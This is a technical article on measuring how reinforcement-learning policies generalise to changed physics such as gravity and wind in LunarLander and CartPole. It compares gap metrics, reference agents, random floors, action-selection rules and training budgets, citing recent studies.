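A craft that leans 16 degrees into the wind loses 28 points as it tilts and gets them all back when it straightens up. It also loses points as it speeds up and regains them as it slows down. If it lands upright and at rest on the pad, its speed and tilt along the way don't affect the return, and gravity, wind and turbulence affect it only through the fuel used.

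The craft starts 9.4 units above its landing position, which makes $\Phi_0$ about −141 if it starts at rest. A perfect landing earns those 141 points, plus 20 for leg contact and 100 for coming to rest, for a total of 261 before the fuel penalty. Falling freely and braking at the last moment uses the least fuel. At the default gravity, this takes 60 steps of the main engine and loses 18 points, for a return of 243. At a gravity of −12, it takes 77 steps and loses 23 points, for a return of 238.

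Real policies come down more slowly and lose more points to fuel use. Suppose a craft starts at rest, stays in the air for 320 steps and then lands perfectly. It scores about 206 at the default gravity but 195 at −12, on opposite sides of the 200-point threshold for a solution. These differences are still small. If a frozen policy loses 100 points at −12, fuel explains little of the loss, and we still need to determine how much of the rest comes from a harder task and how much from lost transfer.

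The random push at the start of each episode can matter more than either gravity setting. It gives the craft a speed of up to about 4 units per second along each axis, and the agent earns points for slowing down. The strongest push adds 97 points to the available reward, minus the points lost for the fuel needed to cancel it. Comparisons between regimes should therefore use the same starting pushes in each.

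### Return and landing success

The cancellation fails when the craft doesn't come to rest, because its remaining speed, tilt and distance from the pad still count in the score. An episode that reaches the 1,000-step limit also gets neither the 100-point bonus nor the 100-point penalty. As a result, a crash can earn a higher return than a hover. A craft that hovers one unit above the pad until time runs out loses 172 points for fuel use and finishes with about −46, while one that crashes into the pad upright at 5 units per second finishes with about −35.

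The success rate avoids this problem but also counts landings off the pad as successes, because LunarLander awards the 100-point bonus whenever the craft comes to rest. A gentle landing 5 units to the side of the pad's centre qualifies under that rule, yet it loses 50 points for distance, which would lower a perfect score of 243 to 193. Wind makes such landings more likely. The return is best reported together with the shares of episodes that end on the pad, off the pad, in a crash, outside the screen and at the time limit.

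### Version changes and known faults

Results with wind also depend on the environment version. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* list two fixes that prompted the change from LunarLander-v2 to LunarLander-v3 in October 2024. Version 2 did not randomise the wind again at each reset. It also did not fully clear the simulated world between episodes, which sometimes made results non-deterministic.

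The version 2 source code draws the wind offsets once, when it creates the environment, and each episode's wind continues from where the previous one ended. A hundred consecutive test episodes are therefore not a hundred independent samples of wind. An agent that stays in the air longer also moves the wind further along, so two agents with the same seed can face different winds from the second episode onwards. The offsets come from a global random number generator, which the environment's own seed doesn't control.

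Version 3 redraws the offsets at every reset. *gmgn 0.4.3*, a third-party copy of version 3 written in Rust, draws them from the seeded generator after the terrain and the starting push. The same seed therefore gives the same terrain and push whether the wind is on or off, as a paired comparison requires.

In version 2, overwriting the gravity attribute after the environment is created has no effect, because the code passes gravity to the physics engine only once, at creation. CartPole's masses have a similar problem. The Rust copy builds a new world from the stored value at each reset, so a change would take effect in the next episode and would bypass the bounds check. An experimenter can test which gravity is active by leaving the engines and wind off and watching the observed vertical velocity, which should fall by 0.0267 per step at −10 and by 0.0320 at −12.

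Version 3 also widened the declared limits of the observations, for instance from ±5 to ±10 for velocities. The scale of the observations did not change. But if a program divides each observation by its declared limit, a policy trained on version 2 would receive values half as large as in training for the same velocity.

The Farama Foundation documents two faults that remain in version 3. In the first, the side thrusters shift position on the craft's body as it rotates, so the torque from a firing depends on the craft's orientation. The source code multiplies the horizontal part of the thruster's position by 17 and the vertical part by 14; for a rigid craft, the two numbers would be equal. A 20-degree lean changes the torque by only about 3%, but a craft lying on its side gets over a quarter more torque than an upright one.

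The second fault is that the observations use inconsistent units. To recover physical values, a user must multiply horizontal position by 10, vertical position by 6.67, horizontal velocity by 5, vertical velocity by 7.5 and angular velocity by 2.5. The inconsistency also affects the reward, since one unit per second of sideways speed lowers $\Phi$ by 20 points, while the same speed downwards lowers it by 13. Both faults are the same in every regime, so they don't favour one gravity or wind setting over another, but they matter when comparing LunarLander with another landing simulator.

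### Policies in wind they have not met

Yang (2026) directly tests zero-shot generalisation to wind in *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"*. The paper introduces prescriptive policy learning (PPL), which uses no reward. The designer sets reference velocities for each situation, such as a descent that slows to 0.8 metres per second at touchdown, and the agent learns to choose actions that bring its velocities closer to them. Yang trained ten agents per method on LunarLander-v3 and counted an episode as a success if the craft came to rest. The wind test used a wind power of 5 and a turbulence power of 1.5.

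| Method | Trained and tested without wind | Trained without wind, tested in wind | Trained and tested in wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | 100.0% | 72.5% | 84.6% |
| PPO | 98.8% | Not reported | 81.2% |
| DQN | 57.2% | Not reported | 25.2% |
| SAC for discrete actions | 0.0% | Not reported | 0.0% |

Only the middle column shows zero-shot results. The PPL agents lost 27.5 percentage points in a wind that was a third of the default strength and took at most 6 degrees of lean to counter. But turbulence was at its full default strength, and because wind and turbulence were introduced together, the result can't show which caused more of the loss. Agents that had trained in the wind also fell well short of 100%, so part of the loss reflects a harder task.

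Most of the unsuccessful zero-shot episodes reached the time limit before the craft touched the ground. When it did touch down, its median descent speed was 0.63 metres per second, almost the same as the 0.65 without wind. The delays probably occur because the reference slows the descent until the craft has had time to get above the pad, so wind that keeps pushing the craft away also keeps the descent slow.

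Yang takes the transfer as evidence that PPL agents learn principles that hold beyond their training environment. The touchdown speeds are consistent with this, but the paper reports no test of a calm-trained PPO or DQN policy in wind, so PPL's transfer can't be compared with theirs. PPO's drop from 98.8% to 81.2% is between two separately trained sets of agents, and the second set varied widely across seeds, with a standard deviation of 26.3 points. PPL's references also use the engine's acceleration and the strength of gravity, which the reward-based agents had to learn from experience.

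### Policies that trained with disturbances

The largest set of landing results grouped by severity comes from a different simulator. Chowdhury and Joshi (2026), in *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty*, trained one PPO policy to land a rocket in three dimensions and ran it for 100,000 episodes. A single severity number from 0 to 1 controlled wind, turbulence, gusts, sensor noise, engine errors and command delays.

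The policy landed successfully in 98.84% of calm episodes, and its success rate stayed near 99% up to a severity of 0.6. The rate then fell to 96.32% between 0.6 and 0.8, and to 88.07% between 0.8 and 1. A test with only mild disturbances would not have shown this decline.

Training had covered the full range of severity, so this was not a test of unseen physics. The decline shows that a policy can do worse in harsh conditions even after training in them. Unfamiliarity may therefore not explain all of a similar decline in a policy trained only in calm air.

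Wind seems to have been the main difficulty. Success fell to 68.10% in the episodes with the strongest average winds. It also fell with stronger turbulence and longer command delays, but these tended to coincide with strong wind. In Chowdhury and Joshi's regression on all the factors together, average wind speed had by far the strongest association with failure, while turbulence had no clear association of its own. They note that separating the causes would require varying one disturbance at a time.

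Of the 3,237 failed touchdowns, 82.7% met both speed limits but missed the pad. The success rule also set no limit on tilt, and one landing counted as successful at an angle of 50.71 degrees. In LunarLander, a craft still leaning that far at the end would lose 88 points. The other study's rule doesn't require landing on the pad, so the two success rates measure different things.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues, 2026) tested policies inside and outside the range of disturbances used in training. It simulated a lunar lander as a point that moves but does not rotate, and compared three stages of PPO training. The first stage, the baseline, had no disturbances. The second continued training the same policy with random disturbances, and the third trained it against an adversary, a second agent that learned to choose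 disturbances that would make the lander miss.

Leiva-Vélez and colleagues varied an outside force, the misalignment of the thrust and the loss of engine efficiency, separately and together, with 100 landings per setting. The baseline got worse as soon as any disturbance appeared. Random disturbances in training helped in most settings. Adversarial training helped more when the disturbances were strong, but made landings somewhat less precise when they were mild. The researchers call these results preliminary.

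Their adversary also significantly degraded the frozen policy trained on random disturbances, even though it kept every disturbance within the limits used in that training and changed it only gradually. How a disturbance develops over time can matter as much as its strength, so a wind power within the training range can still produce an unfamiliar test if the pattern of the wind is new. Their policies could observe the current disturbances, an advantage that LunarLander agents lack.

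## The generalisation gap and what to compare it with

Yang's PPL agents trained in calm conditions had a success rate 27.5 percentage points lower in wind. Agents trained in wind avoided 12.1 points of that loss, but not the other 15.4. The drop alone doesn't show how much of the loss agents avoid by training in wind, and some common ways of measuring a drop make a poor policy look robust.

### The absolute gap

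Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap as a policy's expected return in the training contexts minus its expected return in the test contexts. With one nominal regime and one harder regime, this is

$$G = N - H$$

where $N$ is the frozen policy's nominal return and $H$ is its return in the harder regime. Take an invented CartPole agent that scores 500 at the default gravity and 150 at a stronger one. Its gap is 350.

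The formula comes from supervised learning, where training and test examples usually have the same distribution and a gap is a sign of overfitting. In a physics test, the experimenter deliberately makes the training and test regimes different. A policy that had not overfitted could still show a gap, because the highest achievable return may be lower in the harder regime.

Kirk and colleagues argue that the gap is still worth reporting because benchmark tasks are often unlike the tasks people eventually want to solve. An algorithm with a small gap may therefore be the safer choice for a new setting, even if another has a higher test score. But they warn that a random policy is likely to have a gap of zero, and that the size of the gap may mean little if rewards are not comparable between training and test. They recommend judging algorithms by test performance first and using the gap to break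 ties, or when a predictable score matters more than a high one.

The same is true, to a lesser extent, of any weak policy. Suppose a second invented agent scores 200 at the default gravity and 120 at the stronger one. Its gap is only 80, less than a quarter of the first agent's, because its score was lower to begin with, yet it performs worse in both regimes.

CartPole's 500-step cap can hide a drop in performance completely or make it look smaller than it is. If one policy could balance the pole for 5,000 steps at the default gravity and another for only 500, and both managed 400 at the stronger gravity, the recorded gap would be 100 steps for both.

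### The gap as a share of training return

Dividing the gap by the nominal return gives the relative gap, $(N-H)/N$, which allows comparisons between tasks with different reward scales. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) reports gaps this way for ProcGen, a suite of 16 video games with program-generated levels. Agents trained on 200 levels lost 38.8% of their score on new levels of Maze, 27.5% in Jumper and 13.1% in Miner. ProcGen does not vary physics. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin and Rachelson, 2022) describes the levels of a game as having the same dynamics but different layouts and appearances.

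Zisselman and colleagues also trained agents to explore the levels as widely as possible instead of solving them. In Maze, these agents had a gap of only 1.7%, but a gap measures generalisation only for the reward used to compute it, which here was the exploration reward. The agents avoided the goal, because reaching it would have ended the episode.

The relative gap still favours weak agents. The invented agent that fell from 500 to 150 lost 70% of its return, and the one that fell from 200 to 120 lost 40%. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) counts a method as more robust if its performance falls less than the baselines' at the same severity, and quotes declines of 62.4% and 78.9% for two of them. By that rule alone, the weaker CartPole agent would count as more robust. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts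 in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) also expresses the loss as a percentage of a training score, but reports the raw scores beside it because a smaller relative loss need not mean higher performance.

In LunarLander, where returns can be negative, the ratio can fail completely:

| Nominal return | Return in the harder regime | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | −60 | 125% |
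| 2 | −98 | 5,000% |
| −50 | −150 | −200% |

The last policy lost 100 points, but the minus sign makes the loss look like an improvement. Under CartPole's optional reward scheme, a policy that never drops the pole scores 0, so its relative gap is undefined.

Even when both returns are positive, the percentage loss depends on where the designer set the zero point. A fall from 240 to 140 is a loss of 42%. If the environment added 100 points to every episode, the same flights would have returns of 340 and 240, a loss of 29%.

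### The logarithmic gap for prediction error

Agents that plan, like TD-MPC2, can fail because their learned model predicts the new physics badly. *Before We Adapt* measures such failures with

$$G_{\log} = \log_{10}\frac{E_{\text{test}}}{\bar E_{\text{train}}}$$

where $E_{\text{test}}$ is the model's prediction error in the new context and $\bar E_{\text{train}}$ is its mean error in the training context. A value of 0 means no change, 0.3 means the error doubled, and 1 means it grew tenfold. The experiments trained models in one room of a four-room grid world and tested them in the others. Errors rose much more for models that received the agent's position in the whole grid than for models that received its distances to nearby obstacles. The rooms differed in location and layout, not in physical constants.

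A logarithm suits errors because they are never negative and can differ by orders of magnitude, but it is undefined for returns of zero or below. It also penalises models that were very accurate in training. A model whose error rises from 0.001 to 0.01 has a gap of 1, while one whose error rises from 0.1 to 0.2 has a gap of only 0.3, although its final error is 20 times larger. If a model's training error is zero, its gap is undefined. A larger error also doesn't always lower the return, because the errors may be in states that the policy never visits.

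### Differences in success rate

Success rates run from 0 to 100% in every regime, so their differences avoid the problem with negative returns. But a report needs to say whether a drop is absolute or relative, since a fall from 80% to 60% is 20 percentage points but 25% of the original rate. *PiHand* (2026), which trains a simulated hand to manipulate objects, reports relative drops. With objects at four times their nominal mass, its policy lost 11.7% of its success rate, while two alternatives lost 67.2% and 52.8%. The paper also gives absolute rates, and its policy had the highest of the three under every perturbation, so a low initial success rate can't explain its small loss. But each method had only one training seed.

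The same drop in percentage points is a larger relative increase in failures when the success rate starts closer to 100%. The success rate of Chowdhury and Joshi's rocket policy was only 2.5 points lower in episodes with a severity of 0.6 to 0.8 than in calm ones, but its share of failed landings more than tripled, from 1.16% to 3.68%.

Differences between policies disappear as success rates approach zero. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a robot-manipulation benchmark that includes many shifts besides physics, reports success rates of 0.0% for one policy and 5.0% for another under a change in how actions were executed. A stronger version of that change could hardly lower either score. The policies' ranking under shifts also did not consistently match their ranking in the nominal tests, where success rates ranged from 63.8% to 98.5%.

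A modest difference in average return can accompany a large difference in success rate. Benjamins and colleagues trained one general CartPole agent on 64 pole lengths, drawn from 0.25 to 0.75, and a specialist on each length. The general agent's typical return was at least 30 points lower than the specialists', which they did not consider a huge decrease, but it finished about 40% fewer episodes. This was not a zero-shot test, because the general agent had trained on the same lengths.

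### Area under the severity curve

A gap compares only two regimes. Testing a frozen policy on a whole ladder gives a curve of return against severity, and the area under it summarises the ladder in one number. Dividing by the width of the range turns the area into an average return:

$$\bar R = \frac{1}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}\int_{s_{\min}}^{s_{\max}} R(\pi, s)\,ds$$

Here $R(\pi, s)$ is the policy's expected return at severity $s$. In practice, the experimenter measures the return at a few severities and interpolates linearly between them.

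This number depends on how the experimenter spaces the ladder. Take two invented policies on the five-step CartPole ladder:

| Gravity (m/s²) | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 | 500 | 500 |
| 14.7 | 500 | 350 |
| 19.6 | 450 | 280 |
| 29.4 | 100 | 240 |
| 39.2 | 30 | 220 |
| Average with gravity on the axis | 276 | 287 |
| Average with step number on the axis | 329 | 308 |

A does better on average when severity is measured by step number, but B does better when it is measured by gravity, because the two hardest intervals are twice as wide as the others and so count for more. The averages don't show that A is nearly perfect up to doubled gravity and then collapses, while B declines slowly. The curve shows this, so it should appear alongside any summary.

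*Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (2024) plots a curve of worst-case return against distance from the nominal physics. For tasks including CartPole, it varies two constants, such as mass and friction, on a grid centred on the nominal regime. At each distance, it takes the lowest average return of any regime on that square ring. A ring at distance $\rho$ contains $8\rho$ regimes. With only a few episodes per regime, the minimum over a larger ring is more likely to pick up an unlucky average, so part of the curve's decline could be noise.

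The range of test conditions also matters. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, test LunarLander at 0.75 to 1.25 times its default gravity. The lower half of that range is easier than the default, so an average over the whole range would mix good performance in easy conditions with robustness to hard ones.

### Splitting the gap

None of these measures separates a harder task from a failure to transfer. To do that, the experimenter needs a reference agent, one that has trained directly in the harder regime. If its return there is $A$, then

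$$N - H = (N - A) + (A - H)$$

The equation holds for any value of $A$, since $A$ cancels. The first bracket, $N - A$, is the part of the gap that remains even after training under the new physics. The second, $A - H$, is the transfer loss, the amount by which the frozen policy falls short of an agent trained under that physics.

The random floor, $F$, is also needed, because a return of 20 in CartPole is no achievement if random pushing gets 20. Suppose that the floor is 20 in both regimes and the reference agent scores 300 in the harder one. For the agent that fell from 500 to 150, the gap of 350 divides into 200 and 150. Two ratios then describe what the policy kept:

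$$\frac{H-F}{N-F} = \frac{130}{480} \approx 27\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{H-F}{A-F} = \frac{130}{280} \approx 46\%$$

The policy kept 27% of its nominal score above the floor, but it reached 46% of what the reference agent showed to be attainable. The lower figure includes the extra difficulty of the task. (If the floors differ between regimes, each return needs its own.)

| Measure | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
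|---|---|---|
| Nominal return | 500 | 200 |
| Return in the harder regime | 150 | 120 |
| Absolute gap | 350 | 80 |
| Relative gap | 70% | 40% |
| Share of above-floor nominal score kept | 27% | 56% |
| Share of attainable above-floor score reached | 46% | 36% |

Subtracting the floor does not remove the weaker agent's advantage, because its low nominal score is still in the denominator. Only the return in the harder regime and the attainable share rank the agents correctly.

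The split looks strange for the weaker agent. Its gap of 80 divides into −100 and 180, since it scored less in the nominal regime than the reference agent did in the harder one. A harder task can't have contributed −100. The first bracket measures added difficulty only if the agent had learned the nominal task well. When it hasn't, a well-trained agent's nominal return, $B$, can separate the two effects:

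$$N - H = (N - B) + (B - A) + (A - H)$$

With $B$ at 500, the weaker agent's gap becomes −300 + 200 + 180. The agent starts 300 points below a competent policy, the harder regime lowers a competent policy's score by 200, and the agent falls 180 short of the reference. The stronger agent's figures are 0, 200 and 150.

Some studies, such as that of Chen and colleagues, normalise each task's scores against the same references under all shifts. This keeps the scale constant, so a lower score always means a lower return, but a drop may come from either a harder task or poor transfer. Using a separate reference for each regime isolates transfer but loses absolute performance, so it makes sense to report both.

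The attainable share becomes unstable when the reference agent barely beats the floor. With a floor of 20, a reference of 25 and a frozen policy at 24, the share is 80%, but only five steps separate the reference from the floor. *GEM* (2026), which presents a method for learning from fixed datasets, found a similar floor effect when it changed the masses of simulated bodies at test time. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze, every method's normalised score fell to nearly zero, so the paper treated this test as uninformative.

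### How good is the reference agent?

Benjamins and colleagues define the optimality gap as the difference between the best possible return and a policy's return, averaged over contexts. When the best possible return is unknown, they use the returns of specialists, which are agents each trained on a single context. They note that the estimate is uncertain because a specialist may not reach the best performance possible in its context, and because it depends on how many contexts have specialists.

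A poorly trained reference agent makes too much of the gap look like unavoidable difficulty. Its true expected return can't exceed the best attainable return, so, apart from evaluation noise, $A - H$ is a lower bound on how far the frozen policy falls short of the best. If the best possible return in the example were 500 instead of 300, the whole gap of 350 would be avoidable.

In CartPole, a reference agent could well score below what the task allows, since 500 steps seems attainable even at the highest gravity tested. If the agent scored 300 at doubled gravity, it would more likely have trained badly than reached the task's limit. In Yang's wind test too, the 15.4-point loss that remained after training in the wind is an upper estimate of the unavoidable loss.

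A frozen policy sometimes beats the reference agent, which makes the transfer loss negative. In the Indoor-Training Effect, for example, agents trained without noise outscored agents trained in the noisy test environment. A negative loss gives some information about how hard it is to learn in the test regime, but it also means that the reference agent's return can't be used as an estimate of the best attainable return.

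An experimenter can get a stronger reference by training longer, using several seeds and algorithms, or continuing to train the frozen policy in the harder regime. Picking the best of many candidates favours lucky evaluations, so the chosen one needs to be evaluated again on new test episodes. A reference trained with the same algorithm and budget as the frozen agent is still useful, but it estimates the benefit of training in the harder regime rather than the best achievable performance there.

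Hand-written controllers provide a check on learned agents' scores that doesn't itself depend on learning. Zisselman and colleagues compared their exploration agents' training scores in Maze with those of a wall-following rule and confirmed that the agents were close to optimal. LunarLander's own hand-written controller could be used the same way. If it outscores the reference agent at a gravity of −12, the reference agent is too weak.

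### The random floor

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) demonstrates that the floor needs as much care as the reference agent. Keshari trained PPO agents for 8 million steps on 200 levels of each of eight ProcGen games, with six runs per game (three seeds for each of two network designs). Keshari then tested each final policy for 384 episodes on the training levels and 384 on 100 held-out levels. The floor was the score from choosing uniformly at random among the 15 actions, measured on the same draws of levels with the same evaluation code.

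The study also compared two ways of using the same trained network. PPO's policy assigns a probability to each action. Sampled evaluation draws an action according to these probabilities, as in training, while greedy evaluation always takes the most probable action. Five of the eight games show the range of results on held-out levels:

| Game | Random floor | Sampled actions | Greedy actions |
|---|---|---|---|
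| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |

In Miner, the sampled policy scored about five times the floor, while the greedy policy with the same weights scored below the floor in all six runs. In FruitBot, greedy actions scored higher in every run, so no single correction converts one kind of score into the other. Subtracting the floor is also safer than dividing by it, because the floor can be negative, as it is in FruitBot, and a ratio to a negative floor is not a useful measure.

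Heist gives a reward of 10 for completing a level and nothing otherwise. The sampled policy completed about 29% of held-out levels and random play about 32%, a difference within the noise. In longer runs, the policy's score on Heist's training levels rose well above that of random play, but its held-out score did not. Five of the eight sampled policies clearly outscored random play on held-out levels.

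The generalisation gap is misleading on Heist. It was smaller with greedy actions (0.71) than with sampled ones (1.54), which suggests better generalisation, but the greedy policy scored 1.16 on training levels and 0.45 on held-out levels, both below random play (3.54 and 3.15).

Always choosing the most probable action can do worse than acting at random. Keshari thinks this most likely happens because a policy with nearly even probabilities has only a weak preference in many states, and greedy selection turns that preference into a fixed rule. If the rule is wrong, the agent may repeat the same failing route until time runs out, while random play would eventually reach the goal. Another possibility was that several buttons do the same thing in some games, so the probability of one behaviour is divided among them. Keshari tested this by adding together the probabilities of equivalent actions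 before choosing. Miner and Heist still scored below random play, which is evidence against divided probabilities as the main cause but doesn't prove the first explanation.

Keshari then read the evaluation code of twelve earlier ProcGen projects. Eleven tested on held-out levels, and all eleven sampled the actions of their policy-gradient agents, the class that includes PPO. In nine of them, the evaluation call did not set sampling explicitly, so it came from a default argument or from the training loop. Six reported a running average collected during training, so their test scores combined results from successive versions of the policy instead of measuring one frozen policy. Keshari does not claim that any published result is wrong, and each project treated its training and test levels the same way.

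The agents in this study were fairly weak, partly because of the small training budget, and there was no upper reference. The missing reference matters less in ProcGen than it would in a physics test, because training and held-out levels come from the same generator and should be about equally hard for a good policy. Changing gravity can change both the attainable return and the return of a random policy. For example, a randomly controlled lander will probably hit the ground faster at a gravity of −12 than at −10 and score lower.

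A uniformly random policy is also easy to beat. Keshari suggests stricter baselines, such as the best constant action or a policy trained without observations. Which baseline is strictest depends on the task. In CartPole, always pushing right from an upright start drops the pole in 9 steps, according to the simulator's equations, and random pushing usually keeps it up longer.

### Sampled and greedy actions in control tasks

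The same choice arises for PPO in control tasks. When actions are continuous, PPO usually learns the mean and spread of a bell curve over actions, and deterministic evaluation takes the mean. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares sampled actions with the mean action on a simulated walker with 80 muscles. In one training set-up, the policies averaged 13,829 with sampled actions and 899 with the mean action. A version trained without a bonus for varied actions scored 16,011 with sampled actions and 9,154 with the mean. On a task where a simulated dog must stand up, the first set-up scored 470.5 with sampled actions and 496.3 with the mean, a difference within the variation between seeds.

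Deterministic actions can also earn much higher returns than sampled ones. In *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026), policies for a humanoid robot averaged a return under 20 with random sampling during training but above 32 in deterministic evaluation. Evaluation practice in this field differs from that of the ProcGen projects. *REFINEPPO* (2026), for example, evaluates PPO using its mean action, without exploration noise.

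The nominal and test scores have to come from the same frozen policy, under the same action rule. Training logs normally record returns from sampled actions. Based on these results, an experimenter who took the nominal score from the log and the test score from a deterministic run would find a gap of nearly 13,000 for the muscle-driven walker and about −12 for the humanoid, even with no change in the physics.

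Even when the same action-selection rule is used in both regimes, the gap under harder physics may depend on whether that rule is sampling or greedy selection. This is an inference, since Keshari varied levels and He and colleagues kept the physics fixed. In CartPole, a sampled policy occasionally pushes the wrong way. It has time to correct the mistake at the default gravity, but at four times the gravity the pole's lean grows twice as fast. Sampling could therefore lower the return slightly in the nominal regime and a lot in the harder one, which would enlarge the gap. On the other hand, harder physics may lead to states that were rare in training, where the policy's action probabilities may be close to even. Greedy selection could then choose the same bad action every time, as it seems to have done in Miner.

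Either effect could dominate, but evaluating the same weights with both greedy and sampled actions would show which one does for a given policy. This check matters most when PPO is compared with DQN. DQN's trained policy is to take the greedy action, so a table that sets greedy DQN beside sampled PPO compares two action rules as well as two algorithms.

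## How training length changes a comparison

The point at which training stops and the policy is frozen can determine which of two methods seems to generalise better. In a fixed-budget comparison, every agent gets the same amount of training, whether or not it has finished learning, so the result shows which method gives the better policy for that amount of training. In a sufficient-training comparison, each agent trains until it meets a stated criterion for having learned the nominal task. The result then shows which method generalises better once the agents can do that task.

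*Quantum reinforcement learning in dynamic environments* (2025) uses two rules for ending training. The first stops training once an agent has earned *k* rewards in its last *n* tries. Agents that meet this criterion should have learned about equally well, so the main result is the training time. The second stops training after a set number of episodes, and the main result is the final success probability. A test on harder physics also measures the return in the harder regime, which neither rule controls.

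The size of a fixed training budget can also change what an experiment measures. According to *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a small number of steps measures early learning, while a large number measures whether the agent can get close to the best performance with a reasonable amount of experience. If the learning curve is still rising when the run ends, the experiment has probably measured early learning.

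### Three invented agents

Suppose an experimenter trains three CartPole agents at the default gravity and tests them at doubled gravity. The experimenter can train each agent for a fixed budget of 100,000 steps, or give it sufficient training by continuing until its return at the default gravity reaches 500.

| Agent | Nominal return at 100,000 steps | Hard-regime return at 100,000 steps | Gap at 100,000 steps | Steps to reach 500 | Hard-regime return then | Gap then |
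|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480 | 250 | 230 | 150,000 | 260 | 240 |
| B | 300 | 200 | 100 | 400,000 | 150 | 350 |
| C | 150 | 110 | 40 | 1,000,000 | 380 | 120 |

At 100,000 steps, A has the best hard-regime return and C the worst. After sufficient training, C has the best and B the worst. B has a smaller gap than A at 100,000 steps but a larger one after sufficient training.

Under the fixed budget, ranking the agents by gap reverses their ranking by hard-regime return. After sufficient training, the two rankings must agree because every nominal return is 500, so the gap is 500 minus the hard-regime return. This is a strong reason to compare gaps only between agents that have learned the nominal task.

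A is still the better choice for someone who can train for only 100,000 steps, but this doesn't show that A's method generalises better. The sufficient-training result is also limited, because C trained for nearly seven times as long as A. A might have improved in the harder regime if it had continued to a million steps, but the rule ended its training at 150,000.

The benchmark of Packer and colleagues shows how little an undertrained agent has to lose. They gave every method 15,000 training episodes on each of six tasks. PPO with a simple feed-forward network averaged a 78.2% success rate on the default physics and 48.4% on their extrapolation measure. EPOpt combined with A2C, which trains on the worst-scoring episodes from a range of environments, averaged 2.5% and 2.4%. (The extrapolation measure combines three success rates, one of them from agents that trained on varied physics, so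 these differences are not the gaps of single frozen policies.)

RL² combined with PPO also barely declined, from 22.2% to 21.4%. Packer and colleagues describe RL² as difficult to train and data inefficient, and they don't treat its small decline as good generalisation. But their main finding, that plain A2C and PPO generalised better than the specialised methods, comes from a fixed amount of training, so we can't tell from it whether RL² would catch up with ten times as much.

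Rankings also depend on training length in Atari games, which do not vary physics. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) cites evidence that this dependence can be strong, and notes that training lengths have ranged from 100,000 to 50 million agent steps, most likely because of computing costs. It recommends stating how long an experiment runs and how that length relates to the research question. It gives BBF as a good example. This agent was built for training runs of 100,000 steps, but its developers also ran it for longer to check that it kept improving.

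### What counts as the same budget

Equal numbers of episodes can contain very different amounts of experience. An agent that always drops the pole after 20 steps gets 300,000 steps from 15,000 CartPole episodes, while one that always lasts 200 steps gets 3 million. Early success therefore brings more training data. In tasks where the episode ends when the agent reaches a goal, success brings less. The step limits and success criteria of Packer and colleagues' four classic control tasks give these totals:

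| Task | Steps in 15,000 episodes if the agent always fails | Steps if it always just meets the success criterion |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 300,000 (falling after 20 steps) | 2.9 million |
| MountainCar | 3.0 million | 1.65 million |
| Acrobot | 7.5 million | 1.2 million |
| Pendulum | 3.0 million | 3.0 million |

Real agents start closer to the failing column and move towards the other column as they learn. In LunarLander, the difference depends on how the agent fails. A craft that falls from rest with its engines off hits the ground after about 70 steps, but one that hovers uses all 1,000.

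An episode budget can also weaken the reference agent in CartPole. The pole falls sooner at doubled gravity, so an agent training there gets fewer steps from its early episodes than one training at the default gravity. Counting episodes makes more sense when resets take most of the effort, for example when a person has to set a real robot upright after each fall.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that experimenters might fix the number of steps instead. An agent could then be stuck in one episode for the whole run, so the paper also suggests a generous cap on episode length that is still below the total number of steps.

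Algorithms can do different amounts of learning in the same number of environment steps. PPO makes a few passes over each batch of experience and then discards it, while DQN and SAC keep reusing their stored transitions. Counting gradient updates (adjustments to the network) doesn't solve this, because each update can use a different amount of data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends also reporting the number of environment steps, the batch sizes and how often the algorithm reuses old data.

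Keshari's longer ProcGen runs had about three times as many steps as the shorter ones (25 million instead of 8 million) but only about a fifth as many rounds of PPO updates (about 381 instead of 1,953). The longer runs used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so each round collected 65,536 steps instead of 4,096.

Wall-clock time includes costs that both counts leave out. *TRACED* (2025) presents a method for choosing the terrain on which a simulated two-legged walker trains. With this method, 10,000 PPO updates took 35.6 hours on average. With randomly chosen terrain, they took 18.4 hours, and 20,000 updates took 37.0. A comparison at equal updates therefore gives the new method nearly twice the computing time. (These experiments varied the terrain, not the physical constants.)

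Training time in hours also depends on the hardware and the simulator. *FlashSAC* (2026) uses identical hardware throughout and separates the time spent on simulation from the time the algorithm spends choosing actions and updating its networks. This separation is useful for small tasks such as CartPole, whose simulator does very little work per step. The algorithm's computation probably takes most of the time there, so a ranking by hours may not hold for a slower simulator.

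The ranking of PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 can depend on whether training length is measured in environment steps or wall-clock time. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* plots the same training runs against both measures, for 18 simulated control tasks with six seeds per algorithm. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally reached strong performance in fewer steps, but PPO often reached it in less time. On the finger-spin task, for example, PPO needed more steps than the other two but less time.

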